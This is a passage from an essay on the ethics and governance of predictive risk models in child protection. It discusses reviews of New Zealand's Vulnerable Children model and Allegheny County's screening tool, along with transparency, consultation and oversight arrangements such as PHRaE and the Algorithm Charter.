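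Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reply in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, a commentary from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, that a reliable algorithm can become unreliable. They imagine one that learns to expect severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. After the factory closes, the algorithm overestimates these patients' risk, and some have unnecessary surgery. The unnecessary operations are hard to spot because the tumours are removed before anyone learns that they were harmless. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials can reveal such overtreatment.

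Their warning also applies to child protection, where benefit rules and reporting habits change. An agency would have to keep retesting its model. To find out whether the visits helped, it would also need a comparable group of families it did not visit. If it had too few staff to visit every family on the list, it might choose that group fairly by drawing lots.

Véliz and colleagues also worry that an opaque tool can hide value judgements, such as how much pain a longer life is worth. The cut-off in the Vulnerable Children model involves a similar judgement. Choosing the top two deciles means accepting about three visits to families with no later finding for every two visits to families with one. An agency can explain that choice to the public without explaining the mathematics.

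### Whether machines face a higher standard than people

Dare often compares tools with current practice, which raises the question of how well officials can explain their own decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that officials are less transparent than they seem. People can give reasons for their decisions, but those decisions may have been largely shaped by hunches and first impressions, and the reasons may be rationalisations. Nobody asks a judge for an account of what happened in their brain, and Zerilli and colleagues think it is a double standard to demand the equivalent from an algorithm. They do support a right to the kind of explanation that people give each other.

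This is a good argument against rejecting a tool merely because its workings are complicated, but an agency must still show that the tool is better than the people it assists. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, made this point about research defending "inscrutable yet more accurate" algorithms, saying someone has to provide clear evidence that they are more accurate.

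In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Scott Hill objects that human and machine opacity are different. He says people's hidden mental processes are fairly stable and similar across people, so we know roughly what to expect. AI systems vary far more, change faster, and may discriminate in ways nobody has seen before. His point about stability has little force against the Vulnerable Children model, which would give two families with identical records the same score, though two social workers might judge them differently. His worry about new forms of discrimination is harder to answer, because an error in a national model affects every family with the same kind of record, while an error in one social worker's judgement affects only that worker's cases.

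The four people who made the double-standard argument also wrote the Otago report on government AI with Joy Liddicoat, and they thanked Dare for comments on drafts. In the report, Gavaghan and colleagues ask for independent public oversight of accuracy and for government algorithms that the public can inspect. So people who reject a higher standard for machines can still want a good deal of openness about them.

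### Reasons for one family

Dare thinks evidence of reliability can be a respectful answer to a request for an explanation. If he asked his GP about an MRI scan, she would probably tell him that the scans are accurate and useful, which is what he would want to know. But if he asked why she thought he had a torn ligament, he would expect her to show him the tear. A family that asks why a social worker has called is asking the second kind of question. Telling them that the model scores 76% for accuracy doesn't help them find out whether it used someone else's record by mistake.

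In *Artificial Justice* (2023), the legal philosopher Tatiana Dancy proposes a standard between Dare's and full transparency. She argues that we always need to know how accurate an algorithm is and how it distributes the risk of error. When an algorithm predicts what a person will do, we also need to know which facts influenced the result. We can find this out by changing the inputs, without examining the code.

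Suppose a family's weighted total in the Vulnerable Children model is −0.5, which converts to a 31% chance of a finding. If removing a record of one caregiver's own childhood contact with child protection lowers the total to −0.9, the estimate falls to 18%. The agency can then tell the family which record raised the estimate, and the family can say whether that record is correct. The agency should also explain that the record may help predict a finding without being a cause of it.

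New Zealand law already requires something like this for many decisions. Section 23 of the Official Information Act gives people a right to reasons for decisions and recommendations that affect them personally. This includes automated ones, according to the Office of the Ombudsman's *The OIA and algorithm-based decision-making* (2026), a letter answering a member of the public. The agency must set out the important facts it relied on, refer to the information behind them (with some exceptions), and give the reasons it actually had at the time. If a human made the decision with help from AI, the explanation would probably have to include what the AI did and how it influenced the outcome.

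Neither evidence of general reliability nor a plausible justification written afterwards would satisfy that duty, though Zerilli and colleagues suspect that people often provide such justifications. But the law does not require anyone to understand every calculation. An article in Verfassungsblog's debate on the rule of law and algorithms argues for holding decisions that use AI to the existing standard of explanation for human decisions, so that people can question the agency in ordinary language and the agency remains fully responsible.

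Giving reasons can conflict with the confidentiality that Dare wants to protect. If the caregiver in the example is a mother's new partner, explaining the family's score to her might reveal his childhood history. The agency might have to tell her only that information about another adult raised the score, and let him check the record himself.

The right to reasons also helps only people who ask for them, and families are unlikely to ask if nobody has told them they were scored. Gavaghan and colleagues doubt that individual rights will be enough, because the people affected often lack the knowledge or means to challenge a tool. A family that got an explanation would still see only its own case, so it could not tell whether the model made more mistakes about similar families.

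## Arranging public consultation, outside review and monitoring

Someone with access to all the cases should check how a tool treats people in general. The agency also needs to know whether the public will accept the tool. Dare says a good deal about how staff should behave once a model is running, but much less about how to consult the public or who should check the results.

### The screening principles

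In 2013 Dare tested the Vulnerable Children model against principles for medical screening, which looks for disease in people who seem well. Wilson and Jungner wrote the ten original principles, which the World Health Organization published in 1968. Dare used a version that Lewis and colleagues had adapted to predictive models.

| Adapted principle | Dare's view of the Vulnerable Children model |
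|---|---|
| 1. The event is an important problem | Met |
| 2. Some intervention can reduce the risk | Some evidence, but doubts remain |
| 3. Resources and systems are available | Doubts about whether services could cope |
| 4. There is time to act before the event | Met |
| 5. The model is accurate enough | Met |
| 6. The population finds the model acceptable | Some concern will persist |
| 7. The agency understands how maltreatment develops | Largely met, though the model does not identify causes |
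| 8. There is a policy on who gets the offer of help | Undecided, but the proposal gives a basis for one |
| 9. The cost is reasonable beside other spending | Met |
| 10. Scoring is continuous | Met |

Dare treats these principles as necessary but not sufficient. He cites the PSA blood test for prostate cancer as a warning. Doctors had widely adopted it by the early 1990s, and it seemed to satisfy the original rules. A European trial of 182,000 men later showed how many harmless cancers it found. An American task force estimated from the trial data that screening 1,000 men for a decade would prevent at most one death, while about 50 men would suffer complications from treatment. Dare uses the case to argue that home visits do far less harm than biopsies. The case is also a good argument for monitoring, since checking the test against a list before it was introduced could not have revealed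 these results.

Dare spends longest on the second principle, which requires an effective intervention. One reason for requiring this is that knowing about a need creates a duty to meet it. Dare doubts that this counts against screening, because people in need are no worse off when others know about their problem but cannot fix it. He prefers the argument that screening does harm, for example through false alarms and stigma, and has to bring enough benefit to make up for it. The evidence of benefit was mixed. Early Start, a New Zealand home visiting programme, reduced the harsh punishment that parents reported, but official records showed no difference in families' contact with child protection.

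Dare gives the sixth principle, on public acceptance, one short paragraph. He expected some concern to persist and hoped he had suggested adequate responses, namely the safeguards he recommends elsewhere and careful media briefing. He feared that reporters would treat a high score as a sign of wrongdoing, or present a figure about many similar families as a fact about one child.

Accurate briefing helps only with objections that rest on a misunderstanding. People can understand the model and still object to the state scoring every family that starts a benefit. Dare proposed no survey, hearing or other procedure for them to raise such objections. Doctors get some evidence of whether mammograms are acceptable from attendance, because women who object can stay at home. Families could not have avoided a model that ran on their records, so the ministry would have had to ask them whether they found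 it acceptable.

### The Māori review

Dare declined to assess the cultural issues, telling the ministry that he lacked both the expertise and the standing in the communities concerned. The ministry commissioned a separate review of what the model would mean for Māori, New Zealand's indigenous people. This was important because 61% of the children with a maltreatment finding by age five were Māori.

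Despite his reservations, Dare co-wrote that review, *Ethical Issues for Māori in Predictive Risk Modelling to Identify New-born Children* (Blank, Cram and colleagues, 2013), with five others. Two of them, Vaithianathan and the social work lecturer Irene de Haan, had also worked on the 2012 model, so half the reviewers came from the team that had produced it. Blank and colleagues still asked for much more consultation than Dare had in his own report. They wanted Māori to judge for themselves whether the benefits outweighed the risks, and iwi (tribes) to have a chance to validate the model. They also called for Māori governance of the tool, either through seats on the groups overseeing it or through a separate Māori body.

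They worried about hyper-vigilance, because families with high scores would see more professionals, who might then be more likely to record maltreatment. They also worried about capacity, because the model would flag roughly 2,000 Māori babies a year, who could take up all the time of the Māori workforce for preventive services, leaving none for other newborns. They therefore asked the ministry to find out which services were missing before it identified more families in need.

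The ministry sent a draft to Cindy Blackstock, a First Nations scholar and children's advocate in Canada, and gave her two weeks to comment. In *An Analysis of the Ethical Issues for Māori in Predictive Risk Modelling*, Blackstock (2013) agreed that further consultation was essential and added that Māori self-determination and "free, prior and informed consent" should guide decisions about the model. Consent in this sense must come from a people as well as from each parent, so an agency could not obtain it by improving a benefit form, and the people could refuse to give it.

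Blank and colleagues also saw a problem with when to consult. In 2013 the ministry had no detailed plan to consult on, but officials who had worked out every detail might be reluctant to change them. One solution is to consult twice, first asking people whether they would accept the scoring of newborns at all, before anyone has designed the system, and then asking for comments on access, services and safeguards once there is a draft.

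### How the New Zealand trial ended

In November 2014 officials briefed Anne Tolley, the new Minister for Social Development, on plans for testing the model. A working group had already advised against using it to find families before anyone had reported a concern, at least until services had the capacity to help them and there was better evidence that the model added anything. To gather some of that evidence, officials proposed a two-year observational study that would score all of the roughly 60,000 children born in a year and check whether the predictions came true.

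Tolley wrote on the paper, "not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats". According to *Governing by Algorithm?*, a teaching case on the episode by Bukowitz and O'Loughlin (2022), she thought the ministry meant to withhold services from children at risk, though it had no such intention. The Ministry of Social Development's *Predictive Modelling*, a set of questions and answers, says she was concerned that children would be scored in real time and then offered only the usual services. She stopped the study, and the ministry withdrew its application before the ethics committee considered it. The public did not learn of this until July 2015, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study*.

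Dare defended the study in a newspaper article the following month. A website has reprinted the article below Crampton's piece, in *The stakes are too high for this much stupidity*. Dare pointed out that every child would have received the same services as without the study, and that social workers would have responded to reports of abuse as usual. "Science collided with politics, and politics won," he wrote. He accepted that an ethics committee might have found the problems insurmountable, but objected to a minister settling the matter with a comment in a margin.

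Dare was right about the services, but he overstated the case when he said that the study posed no risk because it involved no intervention. The Ministry of Social Development had planned an independent safety board that could require intervention in cases of very high risk, so some families might have been visited because of their scores. For most children with high scores, the ministry would have had a warning and not acted on it. Vaithianathan, who had led the work on the model, also objected to this. In RNZ's *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'* (2015), she asked how anyone would explain a tragedy to the public after knowing that the child was at high risk from birth.

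Dare's 2013 argument about knowing of a need is not a reply to her, because he was discussing needs that nobody could meet. The ministry could have offered some of these families a visit, though it had a reason not to, since it did not yet know whether its new local teams for vulnerable children could help them.

Vaithianathan wanted the ministry to use the tool and closely evaluate whether it reduced abuse. That is the question that matters most to families, and a study of predictions alone cannot answer it. American agencies later did something similar. Crampton, chief economist at the New Zealand Initiative, a think tank, wrote in 2023 that Vaithianathan's team's approach had cut child hospitalisations by a third in a randomised trial there.

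Tolley's veto as minister is weak evidence of what the public thought, particularly as she had misread the proposal, but the ministry also had little evidence that people accepted the model. It had consulted officials, ethics committees, a Māori reference group, voluntary organisations and invited experts, and an expert group on information security had backed a trial if the ministry adopted Dare's safeguards. The ministry's list of groups consulted does not include parents whose records the model would have used. Tolley later told Bukowitz and O'Loughlin that she doubted the model had ever gained a social licence, meaning broad public acceptance. Brendan Boyle, the ministry's former chief executive, told them that the technology had needed much more work with the public and with the social workers who would use it.

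The reaction was also foreseeable. In *Not on My Watch!*, a thesis on the affair, Ballantyne (2021) notes that several British databases on children had already closed after similar controversies.

After Tolley's decision ended the study, the ministry used old cases to test whether scores helped social workers decide how to respond to a reported concern. It planned to give one group of staff the case notes alone and another group the notes, training and a score, then compare both groups' decisions with those of an expert panel. Officials released documents about the work in October 2017, according to Vine's *Predictive risk modelling trialled for child protection intake decision-making* (2017). The project had moved from scoring newborns to scoring after a report, which Dare and Gambrill also found easier to justify in Allegheny.

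### Allegheny County's reply

Allegheny County published the ethics review in April 2017 together with a written reply, which lets outsiders see what the county did about each concern. This practice is useful, and Dare had not asked the New Zealand ministry to follow it. But staff had already been using the tool for eight months, so publication came too late to give the public a say in whether to introduce it.

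The county accepted most of what Dare and Gambrill had asked for. It gave call screeners three hours of training, in which they discussed real referrals and whether and how a score might change their decisions. It gave access to the scores only to trained staff who needed them, and its policy was that a score should never override a worker's judgement about whether to investigate. It also promised to re-examine the model within a year and hired two outside organisations, one to study how the tool had changed the work and another to measure its effects.

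The county dismissed concerns about consent and privacy as irrelevant, saying that it already owned the data, that screeners could already see every record the tool opened, and that the same staff would use the results. This reply answers a complaint about access, but not the reviewers' request for protocols on people only peripherally involved in a case.

The two commissioned studies mostly assessed whether the tool was working as the county intended. Stanford University researchers, who finished the study of its effects in 2019, found moderate gains in accuracy among the children staff chose to investigate, but no substantial gain in consistency between screeners. In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, published its own analysis with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. They argued that technical decisions about the tool were really policy decisions. For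 example, the developers had counted past contact with jails, juvenile probation and public mental health services, which a family cannot erase.

These findings are compatible, because a tool can make decisions more accurate and still rely on records that many people think it should ignore. A contractor hired to measure accuracy has little reason to raise that objection. A campaigning group is likely to look for faults, but it needs the agency's data to find them. An agency that wants to know about both the tool's accuracy and objections to the records it uses should pay for an evaluation and release enough data for its critics to do their own.

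### Dare's independence

Dare had ties to the people he reviewed beyond his place on the 2012 project team. He, Vaithianathan and de Haan jointly presented the New Zealand model while the government was considering it, with Dare covering the ethics. The New Zealand Family Violence Clearinghouse's *MSD trials Predictive Risk Modelling* lists a 2014 paper by the three on whether reducing poverty is enough to address child maltreatment. Dare had therefore published with the Allegheny tool's lead developer before he reviewed the tool. His later job at the ministry and his Marsden Fund project with Vaithianathan added to these ties.

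These arrangements have a reasonable defence. Few philosophers understood such models in 2013, and Dare could advise on the design because he was close to it. The ministry job and the Marsden grant came after both reviews. Gambrill had not been on the New Zealand team. The ministry also asked others to examine Dare's work and the Māori report, and the Social Investment Agency's *Predictive Modelling* lists reviews by Archard, Downie, Blackstock and Pitama. Dare printed some of the referees' criticisms in his footnotes. In 2015 he publicly defended the observational study days after Vaithianathan had criticised it, which suggests he was not acting as her spokesman.

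All this suggests that Dare makes up his own mind, but an outsider deciding whether to trust a review cannot easily judge that. A reviewer who hopes to keep working with a team has a reason to soften a verdict, even if he never does, and later employment by the client adds to the worry. Dare's reviews are better read as expert advice from someone close to the developers than as an independent check on them. An agency can use such advice to improve a design, but it should also get a review from someone with no past or expected ties to the project before deciding to go ahead, and it should publish every reviewer's interests.

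### PHRaE

The Privacy, Human Rights and Ethics framework, or PHRaE, which Dare helped the ministry design, made this sort of advice routine. The Ministry of Social Development's *The Privacy, Human Rights and Ethics (PHRaE) Framework*, a consultation draft from November 2017, sets out the steps:

1. A project team contacts PHRaE staff as soon as a proposal to use personal information is more than an idea.
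2. The ministry assigns a PHRaE Lead, who advises the team throughout and can call on specialists in privacy, human rights and ethics.
3. The team works through an interactive tool, which asks about matters such as who may benefit or be harmed, whether it needs personal information at all, and whether the project might discriminate.
4. After an early workshop, a first formal review informs the decision on whether to begin detailed design.
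5. A second review follows once the team has settled the final design, and the Lead writes a report on the risks and how the team will reduce them.

By the end, the team must have dealt with each significant risk, or the business owner, who is the person in the ministry responsible for the project, must have accepted it. The draft allows the owner, who presumably wants the project to succeed, to accept a risk if the project's value outweighs it. This procedure applies Dare's balancing method and has the same weakness, because the people whose information is at stake have no part in the weighing. The questions do cover how the ministry will engage with them, but a team could answer by promising a notice on a website.

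The best feature of PHRaE is that it starts early. A database is much easier to drop from an early design than from a finished system, and an ethicist who sees only the final design may feel pressure to approve it with conditions.

The Ministry of Social Development's *Using personal information responsibly* describes the current version, which covers the Privacy Act, the Human Rights Act's rules on discrimination, and guidance on the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori and the British Crown. This version works alongside a separate process for developing operational algorithms and a standard for automated decisions. The Ministry says a review can lead it to change or stop a proposal.

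No statute refers to PHRaE. A parent could complain that the ministry had broken the Privacy Act, but could not go to court merely because it had skipped a PHRaE review or carried one out badly. The ministry could also change the process whenever it liked. A law requiring the ministry to carry out and publish such assessments would fix this without complicating the process.

### Oversight beyond the ministry

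PHRaE includes guidance on the Algorithm Charter, which Stats NZ launched in July 2020. Agencies that sign the charter promise to explain how algorithms inform their decisions, have the algorithms peer reviewed regularly, and give people a way to challenge the results. They also promise to consult people who have an interest in an algorithm and work with those it affects, which is more than Dare asked of the ministry in 2013. But the charter is voluntary and has no penalties, so an agency that breaks it risks little more than embarrassment.

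In their 2019 report from the University of Otago, Gavaghan and colleagues proposed a stronger measure, an independent regulator that would monitor government algorithms and keep a public register of them. According to Computerworld, the New Zealand Law Foundation, which issued the report, called for a regulatory or oversight agency because of troubling results in other countries. A register would help journalists and benefit recipients' groups find out which tools exist, which they need to know before they can ask for a tool's error rates. Neither PHRaE nor the charter solves this problem. A regulator could also compare agencies and follow a tool for years, after the people who commissioned it had moved on.

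In July 2019 the head of Stats NZ convened the Data Ethics Advisory Group, chaired by the Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor, to meet four times a year. Under data.govt.nz's *Data Ethics Advisory Group Terms of Reference* (2019), its members give agencies advice and recommendations, but the agencies make the decisions. Dare was not among the seven members named in Scoop's *Stats NZ convenes Data Ethics Advisory Group* (2019), and the eighth seat was for a representative of a Māori data governance group. He also does not appear in the group's 2023 attendance records or its current membership, so there is no evidence that he ever belonged to it.

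The Data Ethics Advisory Group's record has been uneven. Stats NZ reviewed it in 2020, and in 2022 critics said it had stalled. It received new terms of reference in 2025 and was still active in 2026. data.govt.nz's *Data Ethics Advisory Group* now lists community representation among the group's areas of expertise and links to meeting summaries. The site's *Data Ethics Advisory Group members* still lists one of the original members, the research ethics specialist Kate O'Connor.

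A panel like this can catch a bad proposal before an agency has spent much money on it, and its members are less involved in the project than a ministry's own ethics adviser. But it reviews only the tools that someone brings to it, and a group that meets a few times a year cannot follow error rates from month to month. Someone with access to the data has to do that, preferably with a duty to publish the results and the power to suspend the tool if the results are bad.
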